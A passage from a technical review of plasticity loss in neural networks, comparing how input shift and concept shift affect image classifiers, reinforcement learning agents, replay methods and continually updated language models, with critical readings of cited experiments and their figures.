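Equal numbers of updates would not be quite enough, because a network learns true digit labels much faster than random ones. On the true labels, it would spend most of a long task with almost no error left to correct. A second version could end each task when the training loss reaches a fixed value. In the left column, test images would also show whether a remedy preserves generalizability as well as trainability.

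Four existing studies cover parts of this design, but none fills all four cells with equal training. Lewandowski and colleagues compared the top left and bottom right conditions with equal training. Lyle and colleagues gave both conditions in the bottom row the same number of updates. *NeuMoSync* includes every condition except the top right, but with different training schedules. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* covers the same three kinds of task, using CIFAR-100 for the exchanged labels, and its own methods performed best on all three.

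In the top right condition, a network has to memorise, but it could carry everything it has memorised into the next task by reordering its first-layer weights. In the bottom right condition, the old labels are useless after every switch. If L2 failed equally in both, memorisation itself would be a more likely cause than the change of labels.

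## Reinforcement learning: new observations and new targets together

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives an observation, such as the screen of a video game, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and gets a reward. As the agent learns, it changes both the inputs and the targets of its own training data, so it is hard to tell which change harms the network.

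The inputs change because the observations depend on the policy. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player sees only the current room, and some rooms lie behind a locked door. An agent that learns to use the key starts to receive images of rooms that are new to its network.

The targets change because many agents learn from their own predictions. Their networks estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in observation $s$, with later rewards counting for less. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the training target for one recorded step is then

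$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next observation, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the network's weights. Suppose a step earned no reward and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the best estimate for the next observation is 2, the target is 1.8. If that estimate later rises to 5, the target for the same recorded step becomes 4.5. The observation and the action are the same as before, so this is concept shift. *AltNet* (2025) points out that an agent faces both changes even when its task never changes.

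Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which makes the input shift milder. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, write the distribution of the stored data after $k+1$ episodes as

$$\mu_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\mu_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,d_{k+1}$$

where $d_{k+1}$ describes the newest episode. The tenth episode makes up 10% of the buffer and the thousandth only 0.1%.

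Wu and colleagues then analyse a simple agent that refits its network after every episode. When a new round of fitting starts, the network already fits the old data with the old targets, so the gradient comes only from the newest episode and from the change in targets across the whole buffer. The newest episode's contribution is scaled by $1/k$, while the contribution from changed targets has no such factor, although it may also shrink as the estimates settle. Changing targets could therefore outweigh new observations late in training. Their main concern is that agents learn too slowly from new episodes, and they improved performance by sampling recent data more often.

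### Growing data and exchanged labels on CIFAR-10

In *PLASTIC*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two kinds of change by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10. To test input adaptation, they split the 50,000 training images into 100 chunks of 500, added them to a buffer one chunk at a time, and trained the network on random samples from all images added so far. To test label adaptation, they swapped the labels between classes 100 times.

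Both experiments used the same network, with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and 500 updates after each change. The score was test accuracy at the end, averaged over 30 runs. Lee and colleagues compared layer normalisation with three other remedies:

- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards flat regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.
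- Concatenated ReLU (CReLU) outputs both the positive and the negative part of each unit's sum, so that some gradient can pass whatever the sign.
- Resets give the last few layers fresh random weights at regular intervals.

For each update, SAM first takes a small step uphill, to weights where the loss is higher:

$$\tilde w=w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}$$

It computes the gradient at $\tilde w$ and uses it to update the original weights $w$. The setting $\rho$ is the length of the uphill step.

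Layer normalisation and SAM considerably improved adaptation to new inputs but only marginally improved adaptation to new labels. CReLU and resets had the reverse pattern, with the larger gains on new labels. Combining one remedy from each group improved both kinds of adaptation, and combining all four worked best. Lee and colleagues concluded that a smooth loss surface helps a network adapt to new inputs, while keeping gradients flowing helps it adapt to new labels.

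A growing dataset is a much milder input shift than a pixel shuffle. A shuffle changes every input at once, whereas the last chunk of CIFAR-10 makes up only 1% of the buffer. If the chunks are random samples, the underlying distribution of images never changes, and the network receives a larger sample from it.

The two experiments also differ in how much they encourage memorisation. With batches of 128, the network processes 64,000 images after each change. In the label experiment, that is 1.28 passes through the training set per labelling. The input experiment starts with only 500 images in the buffer, so the network sees each of them about 128 times before any others arrive. By the end it has seen each of those 500 about 664 times, compared with 1.3 times for an image in the last chunk. The remedies that helped with growing data may therefore be those that limit the damage from memorising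 a small early sample.

The score also measures generalisation rather than the ability to fit new data. Lee and colleagues describe input plasticity in their appendix as the ability to predict correctly on unseen inputs. Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2021 to improve generalisation on fixed datasets, so its success here does not show that it preserves plasticity.

### From image experiments to games

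Lee and colleagues then added the remedies to reinforcement learning agents and tested them on two benchmarks. Atari-100k allows an agent 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. Its scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The other benchmark is a set of 11 medium-difficulty simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the agent moves a body or mechanism using only camera images. The table gives interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

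| Remedy | Better at, in the image experiments | Atari-100k | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.258 | 213 |
| Layer normalisation | New inputs | 0.259 | 412 |
| SAM | New inputs | 0.325 | 278 |
| CReLU | New labels | 0.256 | 338 |
| Resets | New labels | 0.343 | 514 |
| All four | Both | 0.421 | 565 |

All four remedies together did best, as the image experiments had predicted, but those experiments did not predict which remedies would help on their own. On Atari, one remedy from each group raised the score, and the other remedy in each group had no effect. On the control tasks, layer normalisation did much better than SAM, although it had prevented only part of the plasticity loss in Kumar and colleagues' experiments with Adam.

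The best remedy also varied between control tasks. On a task that involves turning an object with a finger, layer normalisation raised the average score from 81 to 486, while resets raised it only to 89. On a task with a walking four-legged robot, resets raised the average score from 88 to 632, while layer normalisation raised it only to 173.

If the two groups address different problems, pairs with one remedy from each should do better than pairs from the same group. On Atari, the same-group pairs averaged 0.357 (0.341 and 0.373) and the mixed pairs averaged 0.366 (0.284, 0.372, 0.396 and 0.411), a small difference when each score has an uncertainty of about 0.03. SAM and resets, the two best single remedies, together scored 0.411, almost as much as all four remedies combined. Choosing the remedies that work best on their own would thus have been about as useful as choosing one from each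 group.

The agents had smoother loss surfaces with layer normalisation and SAM, and more active units with CReLU and resets. But Lee and colleagues did not separately measure how well the agents' networks adapted to new inputs and to new targets, so their explanation of the game scores remains a conjecture. The experiments also used different optimisers, gradient descent with momentum for the image classifiers and Adam for the Atari agents.

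The amount of training per observation also mattered. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues froze a pretrained image network and trained only the layers above it. Increasing the updates per interaction from two to four lowered the Atari score from 0.366 to 0.243. With SAM and resets, the same change raised the score from 0.776 to 0.834. Klein and colleagues think frequent updates amplify plasticity loss but are not its main cause, because agents also lose plasticity with few updates.

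### Shuffled observations, new layouts and growing sets

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested harsher input shifts in agents. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that trains only on data from the current policy and has no long-term replay buffer. In their main environment, the agent moves through a small maze and collects blue jewels while avoiding red ones. Training consisted of ten rounds with 100 maze layouts each, and between rounds they made one of three changes:

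- They shuffled the positions of the maze's cells in the observation.
- They replaced the 100 layouts with new ones.
- They added 100 new layouts to the old ones.

The baseline was a full reset of the network before every round. Networks that kept their weights performed worse than this baseline when the cells were shuffled or the layouts replaced. When the set of layouts grew, earlier training helped on the training layouts, but performance on unseen ones was worse than with a full reset. The new layouts always came from the same distribution as the old ones, so a network can lose plasticity without any change in the kind of environment it faces.

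CReLU worked when layouts were replaced or the set of layouts grew, but failed when observations were shuffled. Results from a growing dataset therefore do not generalize to all input shift. However, Juliani and Ash's version of CReLU halved the number of weights in the affected layers, which may have made it harder to relearn after a shuffle.

Resetting only the output layer failed under all three changes, which suggests that much of the damage was in earlier layers. L2 regularisation, L2 Init, and shrink and perturb helped to some extent under all three. Layer normalisation preserved performance on the training layouts, but with shuffled observations it did worse on unseen layouts than no remedy. Layer normalisation can therefore preserve trainability without preserving generalisability.

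These experiments do not isolate input shift, because Juliani and Ash controlled only one source of change and the agent produced others. As the policy improves, the training targets for PPO's value network change, and so do the actions that count as good.

### Moving targets with a fixed dataset

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating the two sources in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call a unit dormant if its average output is at most a chosen fraction of its layer's average. In the experiments described here, that fraction was zero, so dormant units were completely inactive.

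Sokar and colleagues found that the share of inactive units rose steadily in a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns values using the target formula above. They then trained the agent on a fixed dataset of recorded play, so that no new observations arrived, and the share still rose. When they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, it fell.

| | Targets move | Targets stay fixed |
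|---|---|---|
| New observations arrive | Inactive units increased | Not tested |
| The dataset is fixed | Inactive units increased | Inactive units decreased |

Sokar and colleagues concluded that moving targets are the main source of inactive units and that new inputs do not seem to be a major factor. Their experiment shows that units can become inactive without new inputs, but it doesn't establish that new inputs are harmless, because it didn't test new inputs with fixed targets. One could test this by recording the observations of a learning agent and training a new network on them in the same order, using targets from a single fully trained agent.

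Fixed random targets may also differ from value targets in size. Value targets tend to grow as an agent improves, and Klein and colleagues discuss evidence that fitting targets with a large mean can damage a network even if the targets never change. A stricter comparison would freeze a set of real value targets.

Inactive units are also only a symptom, and earlier experiments showed that they do not fully explain plasticity loss. Sokar and colleagues therefore also tested learning directly, by training a DQN with many inactive units to match the outputs of a well-performing agent. Its performance got worse over time, while a fresh network kept improving. The DQN had already been through changes in both observations and targets, so this result confirms that its ability to learn was damaged but does not show which change caused the damage.

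### Whether new targets mainly cause forgetting

Klein and colleagues describe the literature on moving targets as conflicting. They contrast Sokar and colleagues' conclusion with the view of Elsayed and Mahmood, who link changed labels to forgetting because a network could in principle adapt to the new labels by changing only its output layer.

How far this argument applies to an agent depends on how its value estimates change. The estimated value of an observation $s$ is $w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ are the features from the last hidden layer and $w$ are the output weights. If all values double, doubling $w$ is enough. But if the agent discovers that a key leads to a reward, observations in which it holds the key should rise in value relative to similar ones in which it does not. If $\phi$ is the same for both, they get the same value whatever $w$ is, so the hidden layers have to change.

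Even suitable features do not guarantee that the output layer can keep up. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, analyse an output layer that follows moving targets while the statistics of its features stay fixed. In a single direction, if the features have variance $\sigma^2$ and the ideal weight moves at speed $c$, the distance $e$ between the actual and the ideal weight follows

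$$\dot e=-2\sigma^2e-c$$

The weight's lag settles at $c/(2\sigma^2)$, which is $0.5c$ when the variance $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $50c$ when it is 0.01. Moving targets can therefore cause persistent errors even when only the output layer needs to change.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with repeatedly shuffled labels as a stand-in for moving value targets. Ordinary networks recovered poorly after each shuffle. Their features varied in fewer directions, and more of their units became inactive. A penalty that spreads the features evenly over all directions reduced these problems and improved agents' performance on ten Atari games.

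In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of image experiment to study network depth. Shallow and deep networks all fitted fixed labels well. After label shuffles, only the shallow networks recovered, and only partly, while gradients in the deeper ones became very small. Deep networks in Atari agents failed in a similar way. In both settings, it helped to add connections that carry the image features directly to every later layer and to use a different optimiser. With both changes, the agent beat its original version in 90% of 57 games.

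This is a closer match between images and games than Lee and colleagues found for their single remedies. But it does not show that moving targets caused the agents' failure, because their observations changed too. The kind of shuffle may also matter, since Lyle and colleagues found that deeper networks did worse with random labels but, up to a point, better with swapped class names.

Experiments with agents in changing environments support the forgetting view. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) continuously varied the effects of actions and the dynamics of the agent's body, as when the ground becomes icy. It compared methods that add plasticity with methods that preserve what an agent has learned, and attributed the decline in performance mainly to instability rather than too little plasticity. Some of the changes followed a noisy cycle, so old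 knowledge could become useful again. In an unchanging game, an agent may benefit less from keeping the value estimates of an earlier, worse policy.

### Noise and runaway value estimates

An agent can also fail because its targets are wrong, even if its network can still fit them. Suppose the network's estimate is $w$ for one observation and $2w$ for the next, and there are no rewards, so the true value of both is zero. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the target for the first observation is $0.9\times2w=1.8w$. If $w$ is positive, this target is always above the current estimate, so repeated training on this transition raises $w$ without limit.

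In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) looked for both kinds of failure. They trained agents on three simulated movement tasks with random noise added to the observations or the actions. To measure plasticity during training, they gave the network new targets, equal to its own predictions plus random offsets, and recorded the share of the loss that the network removed in a fixed number of steps.

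The largest drop in plasticity came early in training. Noise could speed up this loss on harder tasks but help preserve plasticity on easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity were the main cause of failure.

The type of noise also changed which remedy worked best. Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at all three levels of observation noise, but the combination did better with noisy actions. On Atari, adding layer normalisation to resets had raised Lee and colleagues' score from 0.343 to 0.396.

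Image experiments with exchanged labels can test whether a network keeps up with changing targets. They cannot reproduce runaway value estimates, in which a network's errors make its own targets worse, because the experimenter chooses the labels regardless of those errors.

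## Gradual change and natural data streams

Nearly all the benchmarks described so far switch from one task to the next in a single step. In real applications, change is usually slower, and much of what a model has learned stays correct. Experiments with gradual transitions suggest that abrupt changes cause much of the plasticity loss seen with random labels. Other experiments show that training on data in separate portions hurts performance even without any shift. On natural data streams, the difference between input shift and concept shift matters most when developers decide whether to train on old examples again.

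### Blending one task into the next

Liu and Mou point out that words change meaning slowly. For example, "sick" has come to mean "cool" but still also means "ill". To imitate such change, they made abrupt benchmarks gradual by raising a number $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps during each transition.

For pixel shuffles, they average the two versions of each image:

$$x^{(\alpha)}=(1-\alpha)\,x^{\text{old}}+\alpha\,x^{\text{new}}$$

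Random labels pass through a uniform distribution. If $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, and $u$ gives every label the same probability, the training target is

$$(1-2\alpha)\,y^{\text{old}}+2\alpha\,u\ \text{ for }\alpha\le\tfrac12,\qquad (2\alpha-1)\,y^{\text{new}}+(2-2\alpha)\,u\ \text{ for }\alpha\ge\tfrac12$$

With ten labels and 50 steps per transition, the old label's target falls by 0.036 per step until it reaches 0.1, and then the new label's target rises at the same rate. In an abrupt switch, the old label's target falls from 1 to 0 in one step.

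A third method, task sampling, does not need the matching pairs of old and new examples that the first two require. It builds each intermediate dataset from a share $1-\alpha$ of the old task's examples and a share $\alpha$ of the new task's.

Liu and Mou also designed two text benchmarks. In Random Seq2Seq, the network memorises which five random "words" belong to each sequence of 50 random words. In Bigram Cipher, each task assigns the letters new secret numbers. For each input letter, the network must add its number to that of the letter before it, wrapping around at the end of the alphabet, and output the letter with the resulting number. Bigram Cipher follows a rule, so it can test performance on unseen text.

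The experiments used a network with four layers of 256 units for MNIST and EMNIST, and one block of a small pretrained Transformer for text. The text score, BLEU-2, measures the overlap in single words and word pairs between the model's output and the correct output.

| Benchmark | Score | With abrupt switches | With gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, MNIST | Training accuracy | Fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks | Stayed high, with a slight decline after task 35 |
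| Pixel shuffles, EMNIST | Test accuracy | Fell by about 10% over 100 tasks | Highest of all methods at task 100 |
| Random Seq2Seq | Training BLEU-2 | Declined | Task sampling preserved it best |
| Bigram Cipher | Test BLEU-2 | Fell to 20% after 50 tasks | Stayed high with task sampling |

Gradual change made much more difference with random labels than with pixel shuffles, where there was little loss to prevent and the ordinary remedies also worked well. The type of shift may not explain this difference, because the two image benchmarks also use different datasets, and one measures training accuracy while the other measures test accuracy.

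Some conventional remedies worked as well as gradual change. A ResNet-18 with L2 regularisation kept nearly perfect training accuracy on random labels for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet despite abrupt switches. L2 regularisation did not help the MNIST network at all.

Blending labels also makes the targets less certain, which could protect a network even if the change were fast. Another experiment by Liu and Mou, which varied the step size on random MNIST labels and Bigram Cipher, helps to separate the effect of uncertain targets from that of gradual change. Smaller steps preserved more plasticity on both datasets. With random labels, a step of 0.5 gives the network one stage of uniform targets before the new labels arrive. This reduced the decline but did not prevent it, whereas steps of 0.02 kept accuracy nearly perfect. Removing the old labels before introducing new ones is therefore not enough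 if each change is still large. Lyle and colleagues found a similar result with partial relabelling, where many small changes did less damage than a few complete ones.

Liu and Mou also suggest gradual transitions as a remedy for abrupt changes. Unlike most of the remedies they compared, this one would require a developer to keep the old data and know when the task changes.

### Whether the weights stay in the same basin

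Liu and Mou explain their results with a theorem about the loss surface. Suppose training has brought the weights close to $\theta^*$, the lowest point of a basin. A small change of task moves that point slightly. If the weights are still inside the basin, gradient descent takes them to the new lowest point, and the process can repeat. A large change can leave the weights outside the basin, where they may get stuck in a worse minimum.

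The theorem models each small change as a linear remapping of the weights, so that the new loss is $g(\theta)=f(W\theta)$, where $f$ is the old loss and $W$ is close to the identity matrix. If the basin has radius $r$ and training brings the weights to within about $c$ of the lowest point before the next change, a step may stretch or shrink the weights by a proportion of roughly

$$\epsilon=\frac{r-c}{r-c+\lVert\theta^*\rVert}$$

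With $r=1$, $c=0.5$ and weights of total length 50, the limit is about 1%. Larger weights require smaller steps, and weights tend to grow during continual training, so a transition that is slow enough early in a sequence could be too fast later. The guaranteed radius also shrinks by a factor of $1-\epsilon$ at each step, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ about 61% of it remains after 50 steps.

The assumption about $W$ fits pixel shuffles quite well. Averaging two shuffles of an image $x$ is a linear operation $M$ on its pixels, and a first-layer unit computes $w\cdot(Mx)=(M^\top w)\cdot x$, so blending the images has the same effect as remapping the first-layer weights. The assumption fails in a few directions. For example, if the new shuffle swaps two pixels, the difference between them shrinks to zero halfway through the transition and then returns with the opposite sign, which no remapping close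 to the identity can produce. A random shuffle of 784 pixels has about three such directions on average.

The assumption does not fit random labels, although gradual change helped most there. Remapping the weights cannot change the lowest possible loss. But with blended labels, this minimum rises from 0 to $\ln 10\approx2.3$ at the uniform midpoint and then falls back to 0, so the losses before and after a step cannot be related as the theorem requires.

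The theorem also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around its lowest point. The MNIST network used layer normalisation, which almost entirely cancels any rescaling of the weights and biases before it, so there is a line of equally good weights instead of one lowest point. Liu and Mou acknowledge that their assumptions about curvature may not hold in practice.

Their measurements give some support to the general idea. With smaller steps, the maximum curvature of the loss surface stayed lower and fewer units became inactive. The measurements do not show that the weights stayed in one basin, which could be checked by saving the weights at each step and testing whether the loss rises along the straight line between consecutive saves.

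### One dataset in four portions

Even when the transition is gradual, the network ends up training on a different task. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) removed the shift altogether in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*. They randomly divided a dataset into four equal chunks, so that every chunk had the same distribution, and trained a network on one chunk after another.

They tested the features by freezing the network and training a new linear classifier on all the data, so a changed output layer could not affect the result. They compared four ways of training:

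- Sequential training uses only the current chunk.
- The ensemble saves a copy of the sequential network after each chunk and gives the classifier the features of all four copies, so no learned feature is lost.
- Incremental joint training continues with the same network but uses all the chunks that have arrived so far.
- Offline joint training starts from scratch with the whole dataset.

The table gives test accuracy after the last chunk. Barlow Twins and I-JEPA are methods for learning image features without labels, and ImageNet-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes.

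| Dataset and method | Sequential | Ensemble | Incremental joint | Offline joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 64.6% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet-100, with labels | 78.3% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.3% | 71.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 53.8% | 59.8% | 62.6% | 69.4% |

Hess and colleagues attribute the difference between sequential training and the ensemble to forgetting, and the difference between the two kinds of joint training to loss of plasticity. This leaves a gap of 2.2 to 3.9 points between the ensemble and incremental joint training, which they attribute to a lack of "co-observation", meaning that the network never sees examples from different chunks together. A network trained on one chunk can rely on shortcuts that work only on that chunk, so it can lack features it needs for other chunks even if it forgets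 nothing.

The ensemble has four times as many features, but compressing them to the original number hardly changed the results with labels. The gap also remained with 8 and 12 chunks. Using copies from networks trained to resist forgetting improved the ensemble only slightly, so poor transfer from one chunk to the next is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Repetition is harder to rule out. Each stage had the same number of updates, which for CIFAR-100 meant about 100 passes through a single chunk but 25 through the full dataset. The sequential network therefore saw each image in the last chunk four times as often as the joint network did during that stage, and may have overfitted more. This repetition, rather than the separation of the data, could explain part of the gap.

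In these results, sequential training finished 5 to 16 points below offline joint training even though the distribution never changed. A study that compares the two on shifting data therefore cannot attribute the whole gap to the shift. It would need a control trained sequentially on the same data, divided at random into the same number of portions. Only a gap larger than the control's would be evidence that the shift lowered performance.

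Such a control makes most sense for compatible tasks. When tasks conflict, joint training is not a useful upper limit, because no network can satisfy both sets of labels without a task label. The control is also less relevant to studies that compare how well a network learns new tasks with how well it learned earlier ones, or with how well a fresh network learns the new tasks.

### Replaying old examples

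Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training. Under input shift, the labels on these examples stay correct, as with images from earlier pixel shuffles, so replay can preserve old knowledge. It also puts old and new data in the same batch. Hess and colleagues found that storing 12,500 images from each chunk raised accuracy above that of the ensemble, which already forgets nothing. They report that this closed half of the gap to incremental joint training, but based on their figures, it closed about 33% with labels, 60% for Barlow Twins and 14% for I-JEPA. Smaller stores mostly did no better than the ensemble.

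Under concept shift, replaying stored examples trains the network on outdated labels. Suppose an image appears with its old label in a fraction $\rho$ of its training examples and with its new label in the rest. The prediction with the lowest loss gives the old label a probability of $\rho$ and the new one $1-\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the network still predicts the new label, but with a probability of only 0.7. If $\rho$ is above 0.5, it predicts the old one. After two relabellings, giving every task an equal share of the training data would leave the newest label with only one third of the examples, the same as each earlier label.

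Old examples can also be correct but no longer useful. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and later brought back earlier classes with shuffled pixels. They call this concept drift, but it is an input shift because the class names keep their meaning. The stored images are still correctly labelled, but they don't look like the shuffled images the network now has to recognise.

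Adaptive memory realignment compares a separate pretrained network's uncertainty on stored and newly arriving images of the same class. If the two distributions of uncertainty differ enough, it replaces the stored images of that class with new ones. Standard replay instead uses reservoir sampling, in which every example seen so far has the same chance of being in memory, so if a class returns with as many new images as it had old ones, about half of its stored images would still be old.

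The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard replay, averaged over three runs. Full relearning retrains on all labelled images from the changed classes.

| Images in memory | No shift | Two shifts, no adaptation | Two shifts, realigned memory | Two shifts, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.4% | 29.3% | 49.3% | 46.9% |
| 5,000 | 66.2% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Without adaptation, the larger memory lost 30 points and the smaller one only 5. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large memory keeps reinforcing outdated features. But on CIFAR-10, the larger memory still ended with higher accuracy for all five replay methods they tested. There were exceptions on other datasets. With one replay method on CIFAR-100, two shifts reduced accuracy from 36.2% to 17.2% with 5,000 stored images and from 26.6% to 18.6% with 500.

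Realignment both deletes old images and adds new labelled ones, so comparing it with an unchanged memory does not show which change helped. New examples of old classes also give the model extra training on those classes, which may explain why the smaller memory did better with two shifts and realignment than with no shift. A memory that keeps both versions might work just as well when the old examples are still correct, but if the labels contradict each other, keeping the old examples leaves the conflict in place.

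In *CAMR*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on a stream of 100,000 facts from WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of Wikipedia updates. Their method deals with contradictions directly by storing each fact with its subject and relation, such as a company and the role of chief executive. When a new fact gives a different value for the same subject and relation, the method leaves the old fact out of replay for that update. It retires the old fact permanently only if the new one explicitly replaces it or if the relation can have just one value.

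After 3,000 facts, the model correctly answered 93.7% of questions in their original wording, compared with 88.0% for random replay and 60.7% for training without replay. The method also learns which facts to train on and which related ones to repeat, so its advantage over random replay cannot be attributed to the filter alone. After 100,000 facts, random replay still scored 89.1%, while training without replay had fallen to 45.8%. Random replay might do much worse on a stream where most of the old facts had become false.

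### Web pages from 114 months

A general web crawl contains facts that have changed, facts that have not, and subjects that did not exist a few years earlier. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models in sequence on 114 crawls dated from May 2013 to July 2024. Their three-billion-parameter model trained on 110 billion tokens (pieces of words) from the first crawl and then, in the longer runs, on a further 330 billion, or about 2.9 billion for each later crawl.

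The token budget for each month was fixed, so replaying old pages meant training on fewer new ones. One version of replay gave half of each month's budget to earlier crawls. Another gave every crawl so far an equal share, which left less than 1% of the budget for new pages by the last month.

Li and colleagues measured each model's loss on text from the same period as its latest training data and on older text. They subtracted the loss of a model trained on all the crawls together, so lower values are better. A difference of 0.1 means that perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 10.5% higher. The table compares training without replay to training with half the budget used for old pages, both with the same learning-rate schedule.

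| Test text | Current, no replay | Current, half replay | Older, no replay | Older, half replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.082 | 0.007 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged facts | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Wikipedia, changed facts | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
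| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | −0.020 | 0.020 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting on general web pages but slightly worsened performance on current ones. It improved every score for mathematics and for NumPy, an established programming library, but worsened every score for the programming forum Stack Overflow and for PyTorch, a machine learning library released in 2016. When all crawls had equal shares, the loss on current PyTorch documentation rose further, to 0.119.

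Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how fast each subject changes and where useful text about it appears. Contradictions between old and new pages are only part of this explanation. A page from 2013 contains no false claims about PyTorch, which did not yet exist, but it uses training budget that could have gone to a page about the library. Replay would probably do less harm on PyTorch if the old pages were added to a full month of new ones instead of replacing some of them.

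The Wikipedia rows come closest to isolating outdated facts. On current text, replay helped slightly with unchanged facts and hurt slightly with changed ones, as expected from the distinction between compatible and contradictory data. These effects are only 0.003 to 0.004, a few times the variation between runs. On older text, replay helped with both kinds of fact.

Natural data streams also repeat old information. Performance on a given month's Wikipedia facts often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl, even without replay. Later crawls still contain many old facts, so a model can learn or relearn them from new data. Artificial task sequences usually remove old data when the task changes, which may make forgetting look more severe than it would be on web data.

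### Image streams with natural drift

The best-known image stream is CLOC, which Cai, Sener and Koltun introduced in 2021. It has about 39 million photographs in chronological order, and the task is to predict where each one was taken. The places and subjects that people photograph change over the years, but the location of each photograph does not, so old labels remain correct. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), ordinary training on shuffled data reaches only 10 to 20% accuracy on held-out photographs.

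Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) later questioned how researchers used the stream. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, they let new photographs keep arriving while a model was still training, so slow methods fell behind. In this setting, a simple baseline did better than the leading continual learning methods. A method that forgets less per example may therefore be the worse choice if it needs more computation.

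*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) found that a model can score well on online accuracy, the usual metric, by exploiting recent labels without learning much from the images. This is possible because photographs that arrive close together often have related labels. The paper proposes testing each model on photographs from slightly later in the stream, far enough ahead to remove this correlation. Most artificial benchmarks avoid the problem because they shuffle the images within each task.

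*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* nearly doubled the previous best average accuracy on CLOC, both with a frozen pretrained image network and with one trained from scratch. It measured online accuracy without removing the short-term correlations, so part of the gain may come from better use of recent labels.

Natural drift in images can also be very mild. Ashrafee and colleagues tested their replay method on CLEAR-10, which contains photographs of ten everyday classes from 2004 to 2014. They trained on the earliest years and replaced the test images of returning classes with photographs taken eight to ten years later. Without adaptation, accuracy fell by about 1 point with each of three replay methods. By contrast, two pixel shuffles on CIFAR-10 had lowered the accuracy of standard replay by 5 or 30 points, depending on memory size.

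The original drift detector, which reacted to changes in uncertainty, missed about half of these natural shifts, so Ashrafee and colleagues had to replace it with one that compares features. Realigning the memory then raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points over no adaptation. Since the drift itself had lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, most of this gain probably came from the additional labelled images.

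### New domains and changed facts in language models

Two benchmarks from 2026 show the difference between the shifts by testing language models on new subjects or changed facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter model under two kinds of change. In the first, the model learns three unrelated skills in sequence: using software tools, answering questions about finance and answering questions about biology. In the second, it learns facts that changed between four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. A separate set of facts that stayed the same shows whether the updates damaged other knowledge.

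The second test can reveal what the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing", a failure to replace learned information that has become false. This is the reverse of catastrophic forgetting, and a method that prevents one may encourage the other.

Self-distillation trains a model to stay close to its own earlier predictions while it learns. In the first test, it was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's level on all three skills. But distillation methods did poorly at replacing outdated facts. This may be because the earlier model still predicts the old answer, so the method trains the new model towards it. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers adapted best to changed facts, although it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

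The ranking therefore depended on the kind of change, as it did for Elsayed and Mahmood, but here protecting old knowledge was a disadvantage under concept shift. In their class-relabelling tasks, old features stayed useful and only the class names changed, whereas a model has to discard its old answer when a fact changes. The two tests differ in content as well as type of shift, since one teaches skills and the other isolated facts.

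*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines whether a model retains and can use a new fact after accepting it. It trains models on twenty invented facts in sequence, most of which contradict real facts, and tests the earlier ones after each update. How well models retained a fact depended on how they learned the later ones. Training on varied examples, rather than repeating one, also helped models use a new fact to answer unfamiliar questions.

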